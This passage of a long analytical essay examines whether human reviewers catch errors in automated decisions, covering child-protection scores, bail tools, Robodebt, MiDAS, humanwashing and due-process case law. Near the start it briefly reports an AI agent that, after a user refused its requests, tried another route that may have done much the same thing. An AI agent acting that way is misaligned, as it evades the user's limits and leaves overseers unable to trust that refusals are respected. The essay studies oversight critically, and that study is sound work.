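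A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The share of unnecessary actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually. Participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which left the decision for later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this group approved more. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random.

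Outside the laboratory, users may stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files. The sample includes only incidents, so it can't show how often approval fails in general.

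Even attentive users can misjudge how much control they have. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Those refusals would appear in a log as successful overrides, although the agent may have done much the same thing another way.

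### Why the results differ

The most successful reviewers had information that the score lacked. Allegheny's staff heard the caller's account and could open the correct records while the tool was using zeros. Yan's participants knew what they had asked the agent to do. By contrast, participants in both hiring experiments had little or no information to check the recommendation against. Similarly, Holt's reviewer couldn't see the payroll dates, so she could not have found the back-pay error, however skilled or independent she was.

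Extra information helps only people who can use it, as the bail judges show. Allegheny's staff had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure this decline in any of the reviewers described here.

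Time probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to resemble real screening. If time does matter, UnitedHealthcare could have changed how carefully staff checked the evidence when it cut six to ten minutes from its average review, even though staff kept the same powers.

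People may also put in less effort when the software seems reliable. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. An agency that improves its model could therefore get less help from its reviewers on the remaining errors.

Overriding a score can also mean extra work or risk for the reviewer. In Allegheny, staff corrected low scores more readily than high ones. They may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of starting a needless investigation, which rarely has consequences for the screener. They may also find it easier to spot a serious record that the score left out than to see that a score is too high. The need for a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report seems a weaker explanation, because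 staff corrected high scores most clearly in the top band, where they often needed approval, and hardly at all below it, where they didn't.

The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge may therefore follow the software without believing it is right, in which case more training about automation bias would do little to change her decision.

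Overrides may not affect everyone equally. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright's study of a bail reform in Kentucky found that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Discretion widened the racial gap there, but Cheng and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap in Allegheny.

Finally, reviewers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not normally find out what happened to a family after their decision, except in rare cases such as a child's death. Screeners who learn mainly from such cases will hear much more about dangerous reports they closed than about harmless families they investigated. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that nobody told them how well they or the model had done.

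Researchers have the same problem when the decision prevents them from observing the outcome, as when a judge detains someone. One solution is to use an outcome that the agency doesn't control. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimon and Mills (2022), who gave child-protection workers access to a risk score in randomly chosen cases and found that fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. This is good evidence that the score helped the workers, but it doesn't show how many of the score's errors they caught.

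A benefits agency could measure its reviewers' accuracy more directly, because the facts of a claim can usually be checked. Holt's agency could have an experienced official fully investigate a random sample of the claims its reviewers had handled, including both decisions they confirmed and decisions they overrode, and count the mistakes in each group. The agency only learned that it had wrongly refused Holt's claim because she appealed.

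## Does individual review mainly make outcomes look legitimate?

Some critics think that a reviewer who misses errors can do more harm than having no reviewer, because officials can point to her whenever someone questions the software. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers miss most of the errors they are supposed to catch.
2. Courts and the public find their presence reassuring anyway.
3. When something goes wrong, people blame the reviewers instead of whoever designed the system or decided to use it.
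4. Individual review therefore protects the system more than it protects people like Dana Holt.

Green argues that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require of them, and that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable anyway. He thinks the policies give the public a false sense of security and shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

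### Reviewers who miss most errors can still help

Some reviewers miss most errors. Allegheny's staff let through more than half of the reports that faulty software had wrongly marked for investigation, but people supervising an AI agent blocked 60 percent of its unnecessary actions. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but says the vast majority of research shows that people can't provide reliable oversight. He also argues that reviewers are likely to fail because spotting software's mistakes is harder than making a prediction themselves. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

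But the share of errors a reviewer catches doesn't show whether she helps. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, gives the example of a hypothetical hospital where software diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80 percent correctly. Suppose there are 100 patients, each diagnosis has two possible answers, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The doctor will disagree with the software on 26 patients and be right about only eight of them. If she overrides it every time they disagree, she will catch eight of its ten errors and add 18 of her own.

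A more cautious doctor might override the software five times and be right four times. She would miss six of the ten errors, but accuracy would rise from 90 to 93 percent. In the earlier 10,000-case example, reviewers missed 80 percent of the wrongful flags and still reduced total harm, except when a missed case was ten times as bad as a wrongful flag. Imperfect review can therefore be better than none, depending on how many correct results the reviewers wrongly overturn.

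A reviewer can also decide every case correctly without improving the system. Douek (2022) makes this point about online platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*. Lawmakers tend to picture a platform as a court that rules on one post after another, so they try to hold it accountable by giving users more rights of appeal. Douek argues that online speech is too fast and plentiful for this, and calls the result "accountability theatre". If users appealed one in a thousand of the 1.16 billion comment removals YouTube made in three months, reviewers would have 1.16 million cases to read. She wants lawmakers to focus on the decisions platforms make before any individual case arises.

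Holt's case partly supports Douek's argument. Her appeal left the contractor's code unchanged, but it did more than make the outcome look legitimate, because she got her money.

### Why a judge's discretion reassured the court in *Loomis*

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether judges could consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years.

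The court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, and that relying on them might deny defendants due process. It relied on judges to address both problems. Judges could override a score, and each score had to come with a list of concerns raised about the tool. A score could inform certain aspects of a sentence but not determine them. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

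Green objects that this gives judges contradictory instructions. The court praised risk scores as reliable but warned that they might be full of errors. It wanted the scores to improve sentencing, but defended their use in this case by saying the score had made no difference. Green argues that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. He adds that judges often use their discretion to override risk scores in harsh and racially biased ways, so discretion is a poor remedy for bias in the scores.

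The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because a score could change the sentence in some close cases without changing Loomis's. A better objection is that once a judge has seen a score, nobody can easily tell what sentence she would have given without it. Green cites evidence that people unknowingly change how they make decisions in response to an algorithm.

The Indiana Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* in 2010. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic, and the New York immigration office's assurance that officers considered each person individually did not satisfy Judge Hellerstein, who had figures showing what those officers had decided over several years. These cases are too few to show how courts usually behave, but they suggest that a reviewer's formal power reassures judges less when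 there is evidence of how the reviewer uses it.

### Experiments on public reassurance

The public's reaction is easier to test, because researchers can describe the same decision with and without a human. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues did this in *Humans versus machines* (2022), using a July 2021 survey of 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population. Participants rated the fairness of decisions about bank products, jobs, early release from prison and support for unemployed people. The researchers varied whether a program decided alone, a person decided after a program made a recommendation, or a person decided with information from a program.

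On average, participants rated a recommendation followed by a human decision as fairer than full automation, and about as fair as a mainly human decision. They objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about jobs and prison release. They knew very little about what the human did. In one scenario about unemployment support, they read only that a program gave an employee a recommendation and the employee made the final decision. They weren't told how much time the employee had or whether she ever disagreed with the program.

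Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether the amount of review matters. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentences, bail and arbitration. Some decisions came from a human alone, some from an algorithm alone, and some from a human who had reviewed what an algorithm recommended. According to a seminar notice, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

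Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge. Adding even minimal human review removed this difference among White and conservative participants, but only reduced it among Black liberals.

This is the best evidence for the claim about reassurance. If the result holds outside the experiment, an agency that cut its reviews from 20 minutes to two would lose little public trust, so managers would have no reason based on public opinion to pay for careful review. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a badly flawed process seem legitimate.

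A British experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people to choose between pairs of imaginary systems for processing visas or parking permits. The systems differed in how much of the decision a human made, and in features such as accuracy, cost and the chance to appeal. In two of the three tasks, participants preferred the highest level of human involvement offered, 75 percent. In the third, where council staff had wide discretion over parking permits, they preferred only 25 percent human involvement.

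Human involvement had small effects compared with accuracy and cost. Horvath and colleagues had expected a larger human role to make people more tolerant of a system's flaws, but found little evidence of this. The main exception was that people objected less to expensive parking permits when humans did more of the work. The results may differ from Chen's because these participants could see how accurate each system was. If so, publishing error rates would make it harder for an agency to rely on the mere presence of a reviewer. But the experiments also differed in the decisions they covered and in how they described the human's role, so this explanation is only a guess.

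Opinions may also be changing. Between the two survey waves compared in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), the share of respondents who favoured a combination of human and AI fell from 72 to 67 percent, mainly because fewer chose an AI decision with human oversight. Respondents also came to see human control as more necessary. Some may now want a person to make the decision rather than just check it.

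When asked directly, people say that the quality of review matters to them. *Balancing automation and discretion* describes a study in which 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. Their ratings of three arrangements with different levels of human involvement did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few participants. In interviews, however, they said they wanted meaningful oversight rather than a symbolic gesture, though an applicant at a kiosk has no obvious way to tell which she is getting.

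### When a claim about review is humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise organisations for reassuring people with phrases such as "human in the loop" that present a system in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. They compare this humanwashing to "greenwashing", in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

They argue that the word "loop" is misleading. In early robotics, the machine's sensors sent information to a person, who sent instructions back. Most software that helps make decisions about people has no such return path. For example, the decision by Holt's reviewer had no effect on the model or the threshold.

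Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it. By this test, the Home Office would need to support its statement that humans are involved at every step of its face searches with figures on how many false matches those humans reject. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI was better than people and improved it where the AI was not. As the software improves, review may therefore become less likely to make decisions more accurate, even if the public finds it just as reassuring.

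*Humanwashing* is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how often organisations make empty claims or establish whether they intend to mislead. It also overstates Green's findings. It cites him for the claim that there is no empirical evidence of improvement from human oversight, but he says only that most of the evidence is against such improvement.

Reassurance is justified when the reviewer can do what people expect. According to In-Mind, people often assume that a human can explain a decision, consider individual circumstances, change her mind and take responsibility. A doctor meets some of these expectations if she understands a diagnosis and has the authority to change it, but not if she merely signs it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends that agencies check whether staff have time to examine a result, can still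 detect failures after using the software for a long time, and can override it in practice. Holt's reviewer would fail the first check because she had no time to ring the bakery.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human operator protects the technology in a similar way. Green cites her work and makes a similar argument about government algorithms, where the people who set up the system usually have more power over its mistakes than the person using it.

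Green argues that human oversight lets governments and vendors take credit when a system works and blame staff when it doesn't. His example is the Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise. When people worried about its limits, the agency described it as a mere "second opinion" that a human had to review.

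These two claims can both be true, since a medical test can be precise and still need a doctor to interpret it. The agency could have shown that the algorithm was a second opinion by publishing how often its advisers disagreed with it and what information they used. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the advisers were making decisions or approving the algorithm's. Green also doesn't describe a case in which the agency blamed an adviser for a mistake, so his example shows only how an agency could shift the blame.

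Blame fell on staff after Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green calls it the first known case of its kind in the United States. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the way people had used it. In 2021 Detroit's police chief told *60 Minutes* that facial recognition hadn't failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". By then the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

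Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But he holds the police chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system with low accuracy on Black faces in a city with a large Black population, despite considerable opposition. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If that figure is right, the department was relying on officers to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

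One arrest isn't enough evidence that staff usually take the blame. In several cases described earlier, the organisation was held to account instead. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, and Senate investigators criticised health insurers, not the nurses who reviewed individual requests. Staff may be more likely to be blamed when the organisation investigates itself, as Detroit's police did, than when a regulator or court does.

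The law can encourage organisations to use reviewers to protect themselves from liability. According to Wilson and colleagues' paper on humanwashing, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That would have given companies a reason to say that a human was in the loop without explaining what that person did. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

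But the law can require individual review and still hold organisations responsible for their systems. California's SB 947 requires review and sets penalties for employers, and the SCHUFA ruling places duties on the company that calculates the credit score. Green believes that human oversight would reduce the accountability of leaders and vendors even if reviewers did their job well. These examples suggest that this effect isn't inevitable, although SB 947 imposes little on the software's vendor.

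### Does review protect the system more than the person?

The answer depends partly on whether the agency would use the software without reviewers. In the 10,000-case example, reviewers cleared 130 of the 650 wrongful flags at the lower threshold. If the agency would have used the software anyway, those 130 people are better off because of the reviewers.

But suppose that the city council approved the software only because the agency promised that a person would check every flag, and that clerks working without the software had wrongly flagged 300 claims. The reviewers would still have helped 130 people, but the promise of review would have increased the number of wrongful flags from 300 to 520.

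Green's argument is strongest in situations like this, where the promise of human oversight persuades someone to accept software they would otherwise reject. *Loomis* is his best evidence, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using COMPAS. The experiments are less direct evidence because they measure whether members of the public think a procedure is fair or acceptable, not whether a council or court would have rejected the software without a human reviewer.

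Green also argues that better review could make an unjust system harder to oppose. If police operators rejected every false match, critics would find it harder to argue that police shouldn't use facial recognition at all. This objection doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform. Someone who believes police use of facial recognition violates people's rights might accept it, while someone who worries only about false matches would see accurate operators as a solution.

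Despite these criticisms, Green opposes leaving government decisions to software alone. He also opposes a general ban on government algorithms, but he wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm publicly beforehand, including with evidence that their reviewers improve decisions. Until an agency provides that evidence, he would assume its human oversight is probably ineffective. Holt's agency couldn't currently prove otherwise, because it doesn't know how many wrongful flags its reviewers clear.

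## What would be lost if individual review were dropped?

If Dana Holt's agency dismissed its two reviewers, ended appeals to the tribunal and spent the money on testing its model and threshold, it might well make fewer mistakes overall. Defenders of individual review would still object. They argue that the people who write rules cannot foresee every relevant fact, that people should be able to contest decisions about themselves, that a decision by software alone may offend their dignity, and that reforming the system comes too late for anyone it has already harmed.

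### Facts that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that general terms could not capture some matters of human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

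A better rule about back pay would have helped Holt, so her claim isn't the purest example. Individual justice matters more when the data are right and the rule is sensible but the result is still wrong, as when a claimant misses a deadline because she is in a coma. An agency can write an exception for comas, but it can't list every such event in advance.

Officials may not judge each case on its merits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees, which sort cases through a short series of questions, could accurately model judges' bail decisions from a few cues. A judge who asks the same few questions about everyone is largely following a rule of her own. But the model would still look accurate if she departed from that rule in five cases out of 100 because of something unusual. The paper gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let a person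 override an algorithm. This is a stronger argument for having someone available for exceptional cases than for having someone read every file.

Binns also sees a conflict between individual review and consistency. If one reviewer excuses a late form and another doesn't, two people in the same position get different results. Some groups may also get more careful human attention than others.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that software is especially bad at treating people as individuals, because engineers can give it evidence about a particular person and human officials generalise too. But he finds one weakness in statistical evidence. Suppose a computer's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better grounds for believing the screen is blue than the absent owner, who is relying on the odds. If the screen wasn't blue, the friend's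 mistake would need explaining, whereas the owner's would be bad luck.

Huq concludes that statistics can be good enough for predictions but are a poorer basis for holding someone responsible for past conduct. A penalty based on statistics doesn't deter people well, because it doesn't depend closely enough on what they did. He gives this point limited weight, since governments mostly use machine learning to predict. The point matters more when software accuses people of fraud or of having been overpaid.

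### Does a threshold require a hearing?

American constitutional law has long treated decisions about particular people differently from general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the owners of the land beside it. They could complain in writing but had no chance to argue their case. The Supreme Court held that the city owed them a hearing at which they could present arguments and, if necessary, evidence.

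In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. A landowner demanded a hearing and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to so many people, they can't all have a direct say, and that their protection is their political power over whoever makes the rule. He distinguished *Londoner*, where a small number of owners were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

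Holt's score of 74 involves both kinds of question. She could ask for a hearing to prove that the bakery paid her two months' wages at once, because that is a fact about her. But on *Bi-Metallic*'s reasoning she would have no right to a hearing on whether the threshold of 70 is too low, because that question is about everyone.

But the reasoning in *Bi-Metallic* applies poorly to a threshold. Holmes assumed that people had at least remote power over the rule-makers. Holt can vote for the council that approved the 30-day default, but the head of fraud control set the threshold, and Holt may never learn what it is. She could therefore lack both a hearing and any practical political protection. A threshold based on capacity is even harder to classify. If the agency flags the 600 highest scores each month, the rule is general, but its effect on Holt depends on who else applies.

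When a decision does depend on individual facts, two later cases determine how much of a hearing the government owes. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, welfare recipients must get notice and reasons before their payments stop, and they may speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence. The Court required the hearing first because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting.

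In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court didn't extend this to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had stopped after officials read a questionnaire and medical reports. It held that a full hearing afterwards was enough, after weighing three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
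3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on poverty, and the Court thought decisions based on medical reports were less prone to error than decisions about a witness's honesty. It also judged the risk of error by typical cases rather than rare exceptions, so even the law of individual hearings depends partly on evidence about the whole system.

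Holt could lose her rent money, a loss similar to the one in *Goldberg*, but the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether new applicants have the same protection as existing recipients. Reading the 200 files that now lapse would take the agency about 67 hours a month. This review would have little value under *Mathews* if the reviewers still couldn't see payroll dates. Asking claimants for payslips before refusing their claims would probably prevent more mistakes.

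### Someone who can hear reasons and change the result

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to governance of the system. To contest a decision, a person needs more than an internal reviewer. They must know the reasons for the decision and be able to reach someone who will listen and has the power to change it.

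*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes the case of Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in 2022. He applied for food stamps, cash assistance and health cover for her. They qualified, but the state refused them, and he couldn't reach anyone who could explain why. Legal-aid lawyers later blamed the state's automated eligibility system. An audit might have found the fault, but it wouldn't have given Austin someone to explain the refusal to him.

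Appeals can work in large numbers if the default is right. One of Kaminski and Urban's case studies is the Fair Credit Billing Act, the US law on disputed credit card charges. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold that amount while the card company investigates, and the company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. At Holt's agency, by contrast, the claimant goes without the money while she waits.

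Huq thinks a right to human review could do more harm than good, and he tests this on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Only a conscientious official found the error. Huq accepts that review helped her, but he argues that a system should be judged by how many mistakes it makes overall, and that people who override algorithms often add more errors than they remove. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for procedures that leave people worse off overall.

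He also considers a narrower right, under which only people who just crossed the threshold could appeal, and rejects it for three reasons. People with weak cases will appeal too, and those with money and education will appeal most. The law often fixes which facts count, so new reasons can't change the answer. And if the software lacks an important fact, the agency should improve the data for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

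The objection about weak appeals depends on how many flags are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims and a fifth of claimants appeal, whether or not they have a good case. A tribunal overturns 90 percent of the wrongful refusals it hears and 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | 650 refusals are wrong | 100 refusals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals with a good case | 130 | 20 |
| Appeals without one | 70 | 180 |
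| Wrongful refusals corrected | 117 | 18 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 7 | 18 |
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 533 | 82 |

This tribunal removes nearly 17 errors for each one it adds when most refusals are wrong, but only one for each it adds when few are. In the second case, appeals are worthwhile only if refusing a qualified person is worse than paying an unqualified one. Huq's argument is therefore most persuasive for accurate systems with high thresholds. Even in the first column, 533 people remain wrongly refused, and if Huq is right about who appeals, they will often be the people who can least afford to lose the payment.

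Much of his evidence concerns predictions of crime, whereas payslips can settle a claim like Holt's. The point about fixed legal facts applies to the claimant in a coma, whom a strict rule would refuse even after a hearing, but not to Holt, because her true income was already on the list. His third point is right about the contractor's code, but an agency can both pay Holt and repair the code, unless it can afford only one.

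Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Holt would then need to show that the system was flawed, not just that it was wrong about her. If the system met the standard, a false result might stand. Huq accepts that any system will make some mistakes, and points out that criminal trials tolerate some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But people convicted in those trials can still appeal.

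### The reply to Douek

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a response to Douek's argument for overseeing platforms as systems, the legal scholar Kate Klonick agrees that content moderation is a system but argues that individual decisions are part of it. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook added the video to a database that blocks known copies. People altered the video to get past the block, so staff spent days finding and removing new versions. That work on individual posts eventually helped them devise a better automated method.

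Klonick warns that treating the two approaches as alternatives could undo procedural protections that users' advocates fought to win. She also doubts that audits and compliance reports would escape Douek's charge of "theater", citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that watching factory workers more closely could lead them to hide more of what they did. She objects to giving a government agency power over the "quality" of moderation because the agency could censor speech out of public view.

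Klonick's reply doesn't show that appeals work well, and she concedes that they often come too late, offer too little and give the platform poor feedback. Much of her article disputes Douek's account of earlier scholarship, which has no bearing on how well appeals perform. Klonick and Douek may also disagree less than the argument suggests, since Douek wrote that reform should be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which leaves room for appeals. Klonick's warning about censorship has less force for a benefits office, which is already part of the government. Her point about audits applies equally, because an agency can learn to satisfy an auditor without treating claimants any better.

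### Dignity

Dignity is harder to test because people mean different things by it. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) found in three experiments that people's concerns about algorithmic decisions included indignity and being judged by generalisations. But thinking about a decision being automated eased some concerns as well as raising others.

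Huq argues that a human decision can be more degrading than an automated one. An official may rush, take a dislike to the applicant, or make her discuss her failings with a powerful stranger. Some people would rather deal with a machine. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than a stylistic preference, which later generations might not share.

His argument is strong against making everyone face an official, but weaker against a hearing that people can request, because someone who prefers privacy doesn't have to ask for one. The dignity argument also gives little support to the review Holt first received. The reviewer never spoke to her, so she had no more chance to explain herself than software alone would have given her. The tribunal, by contrast, let her explain her payslips.

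### Robodebt

Two government programmes often serve as warnings about removing people from decisions. Both also used a bad rule, which needs a different remedy from a lack of human review.

Australia bases welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government compared the income recipients had declared with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient didn't provide payslips or other evidence, the government could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and demand repayment of any apparent overpayment.

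Suppose someone claims benefits for 13 fortnights while out of work, then earns A$26,000 over the next 13. Averaging her income over the year counts A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and creates a debt she doesn't owe.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 final report. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million.

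Before Robodebt, staff generally investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records. Automation shifted that work to recipients, some of whom had to find years-old payslips. It also let the department make far more demands. A Senate committee reported in 2017 that interventions had risen from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

An official who averaged the same income by hand would have calculated the same false debt, so putting one back in charge would not have been enough. The scheme's first phase was largely manual. Restoring the old investigations would have prevented many false debts, because real pay records would have replaced the average. A default of claiming nothing without fortnightly evidence would also have prevented many, without requiring a reviewer for each case. Removing the investigators did serious harm, mainly because they had been gathering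 the facts that the rule ignored.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013. According to the plaintiffs' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeal decided in 2019, it could spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter and treat weeks without declared income as evidence of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked. If a person didn't reply within 10 days, the default was a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the benefits in question.

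The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from the agency's review of its first 22,427 automated cases. Its fuller results, released in August 2017, allow a better comparison:

| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If human involvement had cut the error rate in the automated cases to 44 percent, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings, and about 27,600 would have remained across the two groups. By this estimate, leaving staff out accounts for a little over a third of the errors, and the rest came from problems that human involvement didn't fix. The estimate is rough because the two groups may have differed.

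Michigan's cases also show why Huq's distinction between predictions and accusations matters. A quarterly average may help an agency choose whom to investigate, but it can't show that a particular worker lied about a particular week.

### Help for people already harmed

System-level reform was slow in both places. Australia stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and announced refunds the following May. Individual appeals could succeed much sooner. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in five cases that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept using averages for everyone else.

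Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that people could seek damages from the agency for violating their right to due process. A $20 million settlement followed that October, nine years after MiDAS started. Fixing the software in 2015 would not have returned the money the state had already taken.

Individual remedies can also come too late. The Contrarian describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Under *Goldberg*, the default guards against this danger because payments continue until the hearing.

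Even a successful appeal may repair only part of the damage. If Holt had lost her flat during the four months she waited, the overdue rent money wouldn't have got it back. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that institutions should also acknowledge and repair the loss of opportunities caused by a failed AI-assisted decision. That would require someone to find out what each person had lost.

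In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri propose several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Under such a right, all the people whose back pay the software had misread might challenge the contractor's line of code together, without each having to win a separate appeal.

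## Do impact assessments and audits examine the threshold?

Even if a group challenge to the contractor's line of code succeeded, Dana Holt and others would already have gone without their money. An agency can look for such a fault in an impact assessment before it uses the software, and in an audit afterward. But officials in Canada and the European Union can complete the required assessment without stating the threshold, and employers in New York City can publish the required audit without stating theirs.

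### Green's institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to human oversight. An agency would write a report justifying its use of an algorithm, and could start using the algorithm only after the public, or a body accountable to the public, had reviewed and approved the report.

Green would first require the agency to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task, outsiders can inspect it, and it is reliable enough for what is at stake, regardless of whether the staff trust it.

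| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all of it | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether Holt earns too much for a rent supplement mostly means applying a rule, so it needs little discretion. But software that doubles a claimant's income because of back pay isn't trustworthy, which puts her agency in the top left of the table. If the code were fixed and the software passed its tests, the agency could move to the bottom left, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

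If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, starting with members of the public because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. Holt's agency could have given its reviewers 100 old claims with known answers, including some with back pay. Before any claimant lost money, the test would have shown that nobody could spot the back pay without the payroll dates.

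Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. A city department must publish a report on the purpose and likely effects of any surveillance technology it wants to use. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for regulations, in which they publish a draft, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

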